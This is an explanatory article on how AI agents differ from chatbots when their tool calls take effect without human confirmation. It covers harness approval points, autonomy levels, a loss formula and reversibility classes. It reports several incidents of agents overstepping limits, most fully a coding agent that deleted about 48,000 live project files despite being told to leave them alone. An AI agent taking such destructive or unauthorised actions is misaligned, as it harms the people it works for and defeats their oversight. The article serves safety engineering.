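# AI agents that act without confirmation: how they differ from chatbots and what that changes in engineering

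## How a language model comes to take actions

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools and run in a loop, so that its output changes other systems, for example by editing files, sending emails or moving money. A chatbot may run on the same model, but its output goes to a person as text and has no other direct effect. In practice the two used to be closer, because the main commercial coding agents normally asked for confirmation, meaning a person's approval of a specific action before it takes effect. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which make two of the best-known coding agents, both introduced a mode in which a second model checks risky commands in place of the user, and Anthropic made it the default.

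The mechanism that turns a language model's text into actions is fairly simple, and it builds on what the model does without tools.

### Generating text

A language model is a program that takes a text and calculates how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. After "Your refund has been", a model might assign a probability of 60% to "issued" and 25% to "processed", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred draws. This random drawing, called sampling, is one reason an agent can take different steps on two runs of the same task.

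This procedure neither changes anything in the outside world nor retrieves information from it. A model with no payment system attached can still write "I have refunded £40 to your card", and the sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. In a beginner's example from Aalto University's *From Chatbots to Agents*, a user asks a plain chatbot for the current time, and the chatbot can only guess because it has no access to a clock.

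A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in a single call, input and output combined. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to remember what the user wrote ten minutes ago because the chat program resends the earlier messages with each new one. A company's refund policy, or a warning the user gave last week, affects the output only if a person or program puts it in the window.

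### The agent loop

To make an agent, a developer adds tools and a harness to a language model. A tool is an operation that other software can perform on request, such as searching a database or sending an email. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its context, carries out its requests and applies any rules the developer has set.

A model uses tools indirectly, by writing requests. The harness gives it a text description of each tool, with the tool's name, what it does and the inputs it needs. For example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a tool for running commands on a programmer's computer, which takes the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. To use the tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that supplies those inputs. Developers train models to write tool calls in a fixed format so that a program can read them.

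Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle as it runs in Codex, and other agents follow much the same pattern:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request.
2. The model generates output from that prompt. The output is either a message to the user or a tool call.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it.
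4. The harness adds the call and its result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model produces a message with no further tool call. Control then returns to the user.

In Bolin's worked example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The model first outputs a command to print the file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the prompt. The turn ends with a message that the diagram is in place, which the user reads after the file has changed.

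A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and since every result goes into the prompt, a long task can fill the context window. Codex handles this by compaction, in which the harness replaces the accumulated history with a shorter version once the token count passes a threshold. An agent several hours into a job may therefore be working from a condensed account of its earlier steps.

A conventional script performs steps that a programmer wrote in advance, while in the loop the model chooses each step based on the results so far. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that files receipts from a business trip. It reads the photos, extracts the amounts and submits the expenses one by one, until the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit. Even if nobody planned for this, the agent might ask the user whether it should fetch the expense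 policy from a shared drive, and with permission it reads the policy and carries on.

### Where the harness can stop for a person

The expenses agent paused at step 2 because the model generated a question when it could have generated another tool call. A developer can encourage such questions through training and instructions, but whether the agent pauses still depends on what the model generates.

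A harness can also add its own pause, which belongs between steps 2 and 3, when the model has emitted the tool call but nothing has carried it out. The call is still text that states the exact command or sum of money. The harness can run it, refuse it, or display it and wait for someone to respond. Once step 3 has begun, a person can at best interrupt what remains or deal with what has already happened.

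Products place this pause differently. In Anthropic's apps, a user can set each kind of action to be always allowed, to need approval or to be blocked. For example, a user can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Codex pauses when the agent needs to go outside its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems it can reach. In the default mode, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, the agent can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands without asking. It needs the user's approval for anything beyond those limits, even a routine network request.

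The harness holds the call until it receives a yes or a no, and either a person or a second model can supply that answer.

### One refund request, traced twice

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that the lamp in order 1182 arrived with a cracked base and asks for a refund. The shop's policy allows a full refund on damaged goods within 30 days of delivery.

In the chat version, a clerk pastes the customer's message and the policy into a chatbot, and the model drafts a reply saying the shop will refund the lamp. The clerk reads the draft and opens the order, which shows one £40 lamp delivered nine days ago. The clerk then enters a £40 refund in the payment system and sends the reply. The model only wrote the draft, so without the clerk's actions the customer would have received neither the money nor the email.

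In the agent version, the customer's message goes straight to a harness, which passes it to the model along with the policy and three tools: one reads orders, one issues refunds and one emails customers.

1. The model emits a call to read order 1182. The harness looks it up and adds the result to the context: one lamp, £40, delivered nine days ago.
2. The model emits a call to refund £40 on order 1182. The harness passes this to the payment provider, and the provider's acceptance goes into the context.
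3. The model emits a call to email the customer, with the text of the email inside it. The harness sends it.
4. The model produces a closing message saying that it has refunded the order and told the customer. The loop ends.

The model and the policy are the same in both versions, and the email may be nearly identical. But in the chat version, the clerk had to open the order to move the money, and so checked the price and the delivery date. In the agent version, those facts pass from the order system to the model and then to the payment provider, and staff may see nothing until the closing message.

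The shop can restore confirmation by requiring the clerk to approve each use of the refund tool. After the model emits the call in step 2, the harness stops, shows the clerk an order number and an amount, and waits. The clerk now judges a request that the model has prepared, based on whatever the approval screen shows. If the shop requires approval only for emails, the harness doesn't stop until step 3, after the £40 refund has gone through.

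### From chat to action, 2023 to 2026

Experimental loops of this kind spread in the spring of 2023. Hobby projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI took a goal from the user and then repeatedly prompted an OpenAI model for the next task. The models were then weak at sustained work. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, the best early system solved 1.96%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unsanctioned agents on company computers. A later system, SWE-agent, solved 12.5% by giving the model an interface for working with the computer. Much of an agent's ability can therefore come from the software around the model.

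Commercial coding agents followed in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code as a command-line tool in February, as Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) recounts, and OpenAI first released Codex in April. Claude Code's default settings required the user to approve each action, and still did in February 2026, when Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users could turn off these approval prompts. Codex similarly let users choose between frequent approvals and a mode called Full Access, in which the harness enforced no limits.

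A third option, the automated reviewer, arrived in the spring of 2026. It is a second model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. In late April, OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, which reviews actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. Anthropic's auto mode, in use by May, sends each tool call through a classifier.

On August 7, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. People who had pinned a different default kept it, and large corporate customers still had to opt in for the time being. On October 22, Anthropic added that new sessions in most Claude apps would also start in auto mode from the following week.

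According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), most use of Claude a year earlier had been conversation, but sessions now increasingly consisted of long-running agentic tasks. The two kinds of use overlap within a single product. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that in one week of June 2026, about 60% of Codex turns used at least one tool, as did about 22% of turns in ChatGPT, which most people would call a chatbot. Some of those tools only fetch information, so the figures only roughly indicate how often either product acts on anything.

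### Where people use agents

Programmers took up agents first and still account for much of their use. Anthropic's February study classified 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, and nearly half were for software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce were among the other uses, none with more than a few percent of calls. The sample covers only one company's models, and it counts calls rather than agents. A coding agent that makes fifty edits therefore adds far more to the total than a refund agent that finishes in three steps, so the share of agents doing software work is probably lower than the share of calls.

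Software also comes first in later figures, though these measure other things. Johnston and colleagues report that in June 2026 software work was the largest category of Codex tasks among individual users, organisations and OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than five million weekly users. About a fifth were knowledge workers outside software development, but that group was growing more than three times as fast as the developers.

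In the most recent count, which comes from GitHub, agents drafted more than 40% of the site's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the real share may be higher. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and one from an agent goes through the same review as any other before it becomes part of the project. An agent can therefore take dozens of steps without confirmation, and its result will still wait for approval. This review step, together with how easily people can check code, helps explain why agents caught on in programming before they did elsewhere.

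A refund issued by an agent goes through at once unless the shop builds in a step to hold it. In *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK's AI Security Institute examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Software development and IT accounted for 90% of downloads. Over those 16 months, tools that act on other systems, rather than only read or analyse data, rose from 24% of downloads to 65%. The tools are supplied in packages called servers, and the number of published servers that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, many of them for cryptocurrency.

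## What acting without confirmation means, and why it raises the stakes

An agent with a payment tool can move money. It is a separate question whether the agent waits for a clerk to approve each payment, and another which payments the shop wants it to make. People often use the word "autonomous" to cover all three, and then misunderstand each other when an agent pays or deletes something it shouldn't have.

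### Capability, autonomy and authorisation

Capability is what an agent can do, given the skill of its model and the tools and credentials it holds. Autonomy is how far it acts without the user's involvement. Authorisation is what its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, has allowed it to do.

At the online shop, the agent's credentials might let it refund any amount on any order. Suppose it refunds a lamp that arrived 45 days ago, outside the policy's 30-day limit. The payment provider accepts the request because the credentials are valid. The agent is capable of making this refund but not authorised to make it, and its autonomy determines whether a clerk sees the request first.

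Companies already make these distinctions among their staff. An accountant may know how to pay a supplier and still need a manager's signature. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds on this parallel in a framework for ExxonMobil. The framework grades each agent twice on a five-point scale, once for what it can do and once for how much independence the company allows it. Reviewers can't set the second grade higher than the first, and they choose it based on how much damage the agent could do, how easily staff could reverse that damage and who would answer for it.

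An agent can also become more independent without being permitted to do more. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scheme in which an agent at one level needs a person's approval for each consequential action, while an agent at the next level may act alone within set limits. The shop could authorise the same £40 refund at either level. If the agent no longer has to ask the clerk, it gains independence, but the refund policy stays as narrow as before.

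### Five roles for the user

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The car industry's levels of driving automation are a later example. Several recent frameworks for AI agents use or adapt a five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Each level is named for the role the user plays.

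| Level | User's role | Division of work | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides. The agent helps when called on. | The clerk handles the complaint and asks the agent to look up order 1182. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks. The user can take over the agent's work at any time. | The agent drafts the email while the clerk checks the order and issues the refund. |
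| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. | The agent asks whether the shop would rather replace the lamp, then handles the rest. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. | The agent prepares the £40 refund and waits for the clerk's yes. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision. The user can read its logs and has an emergency off switch. | The agent refunds the order and emails the customer. The clerk can read about it afterwards. |

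The essay's main claim is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that it doesn't simply follow from how capable the agent is. To show this, Feng and colleagues keep an agent's abilities constant by fixing its model, tools and working environment, then describe how it would handle the same research request at every level. A user acting as an operator picks the sources, and the agent summarises them on request. When the user is an approver, the agent does the research alone and returns only to get a password or confirm the report's format.

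Some products make this choice a setting. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for mine dispatchers in which each agent can suggest an action, act after approval or act automatically. The dispatchers' organisation can choose a different setting for each kind of situation. The automatic setting covers only reversible actions that someone has authorised in advance.

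The developer isn't the only one who decides how much an agent does without confirmation. Anthropic concluded from its study of agents in use that the model, the user and the product together determine how autonomous an agent is in practice. A model may stop to ask a question that no setting required, and a user may turn off every confirmation prompt the developer added.

The way Feng and colleagues propose to measure autonomy also depends on capability. A tester would let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then add more and more help from a user until the agent passes, and assign the level from the amount of help it needed. This measures how much supervision the agent needs, so an agent that passes every task alone would score as level 5 even if its developer had built it to ask before each payment.

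Zheng and colleagues object that the scale gives no method for choosing a suitable level, because it leaves out the agent's abilities and the consequences of its actions. Safin and Balta (2026) partly answer this in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. They argue that people have fewer chances to correct errors as autonomy rises, so a developer who wants reliable results should also narrow what the agent can reach. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries to an internal page can reasonably run by itself, because it can't alter official records. But when an agent can send formal notices, Safin and Balta would keep a person in charge of each step.

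### Testing the definition

A level describes an agent as a whole, not whether each of its actions was confirmed. An agent at level 4 might make two hundred tool calls and ask about two of them, so the other 198 take effect without confirmation. The "user" in the Knight scale can also be an AI system, so an agent whose calls go to an automated reviewer could count as level 4 even though no person has approved anything. Here, an agent acts without confirmation whenever a tool call takes effect and no person has approved that specific call.

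TechTarget's *AI agent vs. chatbot* gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that mostly answers questions but can also cancel an order, and suggests classifying it by its main purpose. If the concern is errors, it is more useful to classify each output. Cancelling an order is an action, while telling a customer the opening hours is chat, whatever the shop calls the product.

A chatbot whose wrong advice a customer follows is harder to place. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's page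 on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

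By the definition above, this chatbot was not an agent acting without confirmation, because its only direct effect was text on a screen and a human, Moffatt, decided to buy the tickets. (Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and it may not have used a language model.) But the tribunal treated the chatbot's reply as Air Canada's own statement, so for the airline the reply was somewhat like an action. When text can commit an organisation to something, chatbots and agents differ less than the definitions suggest.

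Ordinary software already acts without confirmation. For example, a shop might run a script every night that refunds any order the courier has marked as lost, without anyone approving the individual payments. But anyone who reads the script's rule can work out what it will do with a given order. When an agent decides that a customer's photo shows a cracked base and pays £40, nobody has approved that payment and no written rule fully determines it.

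A user may also approve a plan but not its steps. If an agent proposes to refund everyone who bought a lamp from a faulty batch and lists forty order numbers with amounts, a clerk who agrees has confirmed forty refunds. Without the list, the clerk has approved only a goal, and the agent will work out for itself who bought from the batch. Those refunds take effect without confirmation, even though the clerk approved the plan.

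A clerk who clicks "approve" all day without reading satisfies the definition of confirmation, since the harness waited and a person agreed. The click still authorises each refund and makes the clerk answerable for it, but it doesn't stop errors. Feng and colleagues list this rubber stamping as an open problem for agents at level 4. So it matters how many errors people catch, as well as whether an approval step exists.

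### The argument from missing confirmation

The argument that agents raise the stakes of an error has four premises:

1. Confirmation gives a person the chance to stop an error before it takes effect. It also grants authority for the action and settles who answers for it.
2. Without confirmation, errors that a person would have stopped go through.
3. Agents act faster than people can step in.
4. People cannot undo some of the effects.

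An agent that acts without confirmation does more damage than one that needs it, even if the model makes mistakes at the same rate.

Removing confirmation also affects authority and responsibility. When a clerk approves a £40 refund on order 1182, the shop has agreed to that payment and knows which employee agreed. When the agent pays unasked, its authority comes from a general policy someone wrote before the lamp arrived broken. If the refund is wrong, the shop has to ask who wrote the policy, who chose the tools and who switched off the confirmation prompts. Zheng and colleagues similarly trace the failures of agents that work without step-by-step supervision more often to design than to execution. The shop still bears the loss, as Air Canada did, but it has a harder time finding the decision that caused it.

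**People make mistakes too**

One objection is that the argument compares agents with an ideal employee. Amazon raised a similar objection after a December 2025 disruption at its cloud division that involved Kiro, its AI coding tool. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises *Financial Times* reporting, the outage lasted 13 hours, and engineers had let Kiro, which had an operator's permissions, make changes that nobody had to review. Amazon replied that the interruption was brief, affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions, and came from a misconfigured access role that could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that an AI agent made this one.

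The two accounts differ on the facts, but their explanations of the cause are compatible. Amazon points to capability, saying the role allowed too much, while the newspaper points to autonomy, since nobody had to review the change before it was made. Either a narrower role or a mandatory review might have prevented the disruption, and AWS reportedly introduced both kinds of safeguard afterwards.

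Removing a human check lets more of an agent's errors through, even if the human would make more errors working alone. Suppose a model gets 1% of refunds wrong, and a clerk who checks them catches four errors in five. An error then has to get past both the model and the clerk, so only 0.2% of refunds go wrong. Without the check, 1% do. But a shop might instead be choosing between an unsupervised agent and an unsupervised clerk. If the clerk alone gets 2% of refunds wrong, the agent is the safer choice. The benefit of checking a given agent is therefore a reason to keep the check, but it doesn't show whether agents make more mistakes than staff do.

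**Chatbots cause harm as well**

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They note that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, while agents can cause it directly. The person who acts on a chatbot's output is a safeguard only if they can tell good output from bad. The shop's clerk can check by opening order 1182. But Moffatt had the chatbot's answer and a link to a page that contradicted it, and the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the website to trust.

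When readers can't check a chatbot's answers, they catch few of its errors, and the chatbot can be about as dangerous as an agent that does the same thing without confirmation. An agent's errors, however, take effect even when somebody nearby could easily have spotted them.

**How fast an agent can do damage**

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, and the account rests on the developer's word. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* publicized the report, and other outlets added details.

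The developer was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The job had eleven repair tasks, and InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the first ten went smoothly. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project where the agent could test its fixes. The developer had told the agent to leave the original files alone.

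Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest account of what happened next:

1. The agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy.
2. The old copy contained 614 Windows junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk, in this case to the live project.
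3. The new script followed the junctions and deleted what it found at the other end.
4. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were files in the old mirror. The rest were the developer's working files.
5. The deletions also reached the folder that held the project's version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.
6. Once the script had finished, the agent wrote to the developer: "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something."

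The script deleted more than 500 files a second. Even a developer who was watching the screen and understood the problem within ten seconds would have lost thousands of files before reaching the keyboard. Interrupting an agent protects against damage only when the damage accumulates slowly. Confirmation avoids this limit because the harness waits until the person answers.

Confirmation might not have saved these files. An approval prompt would have shown one command that runs a clean-up script, and the developer did want the old mirror gone. To spot the danger, a reviewer would have had to read the script and remember that the mirror contained links to the live project. The instruction to leave the original files alone didn't help either, because the agent was still able to delete files it wasn't authorised to touch. A sandbox that blocked writes outside the mirror could have stopped the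 deletions even if nobody had noticed the danger. Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox runs on Windows only if the user has installed a Linux layer called WSL2.

**Agents can notice their own mistakes**

An agent can sometimes catch an error that nobody else is checking for. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of these stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and 11% asked for approval or confirmation before an action. These stops provide real protection, although the researchers warn that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

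Catching an error is worth more before the agent acts than after. A refund agent that rereads an order and spots the wrong amount before it emits the call has done the clerk's job. If it spots the error afterwards, it can only try to repair the damage, and in the 48,000-file case the agent could only report it. The repair is also an unconfirmed action, and the same misunderstanding can carry over into it. In August 2026, an agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an earlier error (Tom's Hardware, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*).

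**Effects that nobody can reverse**

The last premise, that some actions cannot be undone, is the least controversial. The shop can correct a wrong entry in its own order system, but it cannot unsend an email, and it may never recover a refund sent to the wrong person. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that saves its changes in version control, where a programmer can restore the old version, with an agent that sends control commands to a chemical plant. Safin and Balta add that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it. A clerk's approval makes a mistaken payment less likely but doesn't help the shop get the money back.

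### Putting numbers on it

One can combine these premises in a formula for the expected loss:

loss = N·p·(1−c)·[r·k + (1−r)·s]

- N is the number of actions the agent takes.
- p is the share of actions that are wrong.
- c is the share of errors that someone or something catches before they take effect.
- r is the share of the remaining errors from which the shop can recover.
- k is the average cost of repairing a recoverable error.
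- s is the average loss from an unrecoverable one.

The first part, N·p·(1−c), gives the number of errors that take effect. The part in square brackets gives their average cost.

Suppose a larger shop's agent handles 10,000 refunds and gets 1% of them wrong. Staff can fix nine in ten of these errors for $5 each, say by correcting the amount, and each of the others loses the shop $200. If nobody checks the refunds, all 100 errors take effect at an average cost of $24.50 (0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $200), and the shop loses $2,450. If a clerk catches 80% of the errors before they take effect, the loss falls to $490, even though the agent makes just as many errors.

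Of the $24.50 average, $20 comes from the one error in ten that the shop can't recover from. The shop could therefore also cut the loss by making more errors recoverable, for instance by holding each refund for a day before sending it. Or, if it can tell in advance which refunds would be hard to get back, it could have the clerk check only those.

| What the shop does | Errors that take effect | Expected loss |
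|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 100 | $2,450 |
| Has a clerk check every refund and catch 80% of errors | 20 | $490 |
| Checks nothing, but makes 99% of errors recoverable | 100 | $695 |
| Has a clerk check only the hard-to-recover refunds and catch 80% of those errors | 92 | $850 |

Before counting the clerk's time, checking every refund saves $1,960, or just under 20 cents per refund. At a wage of $20 an hour, that pays for about 35 seconds of checking. If a proper check takes two minutes, checking all 10,000 refunds costs roughly $6,700, far more than it saves. If hard-to-recover refunds make up a tenth of the total, checking only those costs about $670 and saves $1,600. An approval step can therefore reduce errors and still cost more than it saves, which helps explain why companies want to drop it for routine actions.

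These figures are illustrative, and the formula leaves a good deal out. It treats a refund as one action, although an agent takes several steps and can go wrong at any of them. It also gives only an average. If the agent has a 1% chance of misreading the policy and getting all 10,000 refunds wrong, instead of making 100 scattered mistakes, the expected loss without checks is still $2,450. But if it does misread the policy, the shop loses $245,000, and a fast agent may get through the whole batch before anyone looks at the accounts. The average loss s can be misleading for the same reason. An agent that works on a developer's only copy of a project may do no harm for months and then lose all of it.

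Speed lowers c, because people have less time to catch errors, and raises N, because the agent can do more in a day. If the shop's agent handles ten times as many refunds as the clerk could, its error rate must be a tenth of the clerk's to keep the total loss the same.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Nobody has published good estimates of all these quantities for real deployments, but Anthropic's February 2026 study gives some idea of how much checking goes on. The company had Claude assess 998,481 tool calls for human involvement, safeguards and reversibility, using context that included the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions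 appeared irreversible.

These numbers are less reassuring than they look, because a human can be involved "in some way" without approving the specific call. When the researchers checked Claude's judgements by hand, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so they treat the figure as an upper bound. There are also errors in the other direction, since a customer's system may include a review that doesn't appear in the API traffic. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests with nothing real at stake.

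The 0.8% also depends heavily on who uses agents. Much of the sample is software work, where a programmer can usually reverse an edit. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. One of the refund agent's three calls sends such an email, so by this measure a third of its actions are irreversible. Even 0.8% of the sample comes to about 8,000 calls. The formula requires the irreversible share of errors, which could be higher or lower than the share of all actions.

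People also seem to supervise harder work less closely. A human appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its own product. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic thinks people stop approving each action as they gain experience, and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

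That reading is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data. Claude Code's default at the time required approval, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they never liked. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to carry on alone.

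Watching an agent also works better for some tasks than others. A programmer can interrupt an agent halfway through a bad edit and discard the edit. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, which leaves plenty of time to notice a mistake. A refund, however, takes effect in one call, so the payment provider has already accepted it by the time a clerk watching the log sees it.

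The study contains some evidence for giving agents more autonomy. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If a better model makes fewer errors, its users can catch a smaller share of them without greater losses. In the refund example, the shop loses the same $490 whether the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and the clerk catches 80% of the errors, or the agent gets 0.5% wrong and the clerk catches 60%.

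## Which actions can be undone

In the loss formula, r is the share of errors from which the shop can recover. A list of commands isn't enough to determine r, because a deleted file takes a programmer a few seconds to restore if there is a copy on another disk, and perhaps months to recreate if there isn't.

Whether an action is reversible depends on the principal and the means of recovery they have available. An action is irreversible for a principal who can't use those means to restore what it changed or acceptably make up for it. A reversible command can become irreversible if someone switches off the backups. The company that hosts a database may also be able to undo a command that the customer renting it can't.

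Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, put unsaved drafts into test forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it with the browser's own command. Chromium and Firefox restored the whole draft in a plain text box, but Safari left the box empty. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers, and a draft that the page had been saving to the browser's local storage survived in all three. Waghmare and Sufi ran the browsers in different ways, so the results don't prove that Safari is worse at restoring drafts. They do show that the same action can be undone in some cases and not others, depending on what saved the text and how the user tries to get it back.

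### Three conditions for exact restoration

According to Waghmare and Sufi, a principal can restore exactly what was there before only if three conditions hold:

1. A version history or a copy made beforehand contains the earlier state in full.
2. The principal can already write that state back, without another person having to step in.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

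Each condition can fail while the others hold. A log of every refund meets the first condition, but the shop can't use it to take the money back. When the coding agent deleted 48,218 files, the first condition failed because the deletions also reached the folder with the version history. The second fails when a clerk lacks permission to reopen a closed customer account, even if the manager could do it in one click. If the agent emails one customer's address to another, the third fails even if the shop has copies of all its data.

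### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, and suggest how freely an agent should use each. The shop's agent has only three tools, so two of the examples below involve actions slightly beyond what those tools can do.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | At the online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act | Reading order 1182 |
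| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state, with all three conditions met | Act, then notify | Editing an internal note on the order, if the shop keeps old versions |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Issuing a refund that the payment provider will still cancel for a fixed fee |
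| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Issuing a refund that the shop can get back only by asking the customer |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do it | Never act alone | Emailing the customer |

The refund appears twice because its class depends on the payment provider's terms and on how much time has passed. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class, and a call that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4.

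The r in the loss formula counts errors, so a label on a tool isn't quite the same thing. If the agent refunds £30 instead of £40, a second refund of £10 corrects the error. If it refunds £400, the shop has to ask the customer to return £360. The same tool can make both errors, so its label has to allow for the one that is harder to undo.

Taken literally, the rule for R4 would stop the agent from sending any email by itself, even one confirming a correct £40 refund, but Waghmare and Sufi don't intend the classes to replace a judgement of how serious an action is. They count a message meant for an outsider as a disclosure, which is R4, but a refund keeps its own class if the payment provider automatically notifies the customer. A reviewer who counted every such notification as a disclosure would rate many more tools R4.

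### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers. They put 333 (62.1%) in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. R0 tools change nothing, and more than half of the other 203 are R4.

These labels are drafts written with AI assistance. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools, set two aside for lack of evidence and rated the rest. Only 75 of the 148 ratings (50.7%) matched the labels, while 67 were higher and six lower. Sufi co-wrote the paper and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them, so the check was not independent.

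Most of the disagreement is in the middle of the scale. Sufi's ratings matched 28 of the 34 sampled R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but only one of the 31 R1 labels. Sufi rated fifteen of the other R1 tools R2, ten R3 and five R4. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, which lowers the overall match rate because these make up less than a tenth of the registry. Weighting each class by its real size gives about 74% agreement. It also raises the share of R4 tools from 21.5% to about 31%, because most of Sufi's changes were to higher ratings.

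The middle classes are understandably the hardest to label. A tool's description usually shows whether it only reads data or sends a message to a stranger. Whether someone can restore a changed record depends on the backups and permissions of whoever installs the tool, and no description includes those.

The protocol lets developers attach hints to a tool, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes, which differed from their own labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. The hints have no equivalent of R2, which covers actions such as a booking that the user can cancel for a fee. If a harness asked for approval from R2 upwards, the hints and the labels would lead to different decisions on 61 tools. For 20 of those, a harness that relied on the hints would run the call without asking.

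### When restoring the old state erases newer work

A complete backup can itself do damage if somebody has worked on the data since. Waghmare and Sufi had a tool edit a text file, added a colleague's later edit to a different paragraph, and then tried to undo the tool's edit in three ways:

- Restoring the whole saved copy removed the tool's edit and erased the colleague's.
- Restoring the copy only if the file hadn't changed since left both edits in place for a person to sort out.
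- A three-way merge, which works out each side's changes by comparing both with the saved copy, removed the tool's edit and kept the colleague's.
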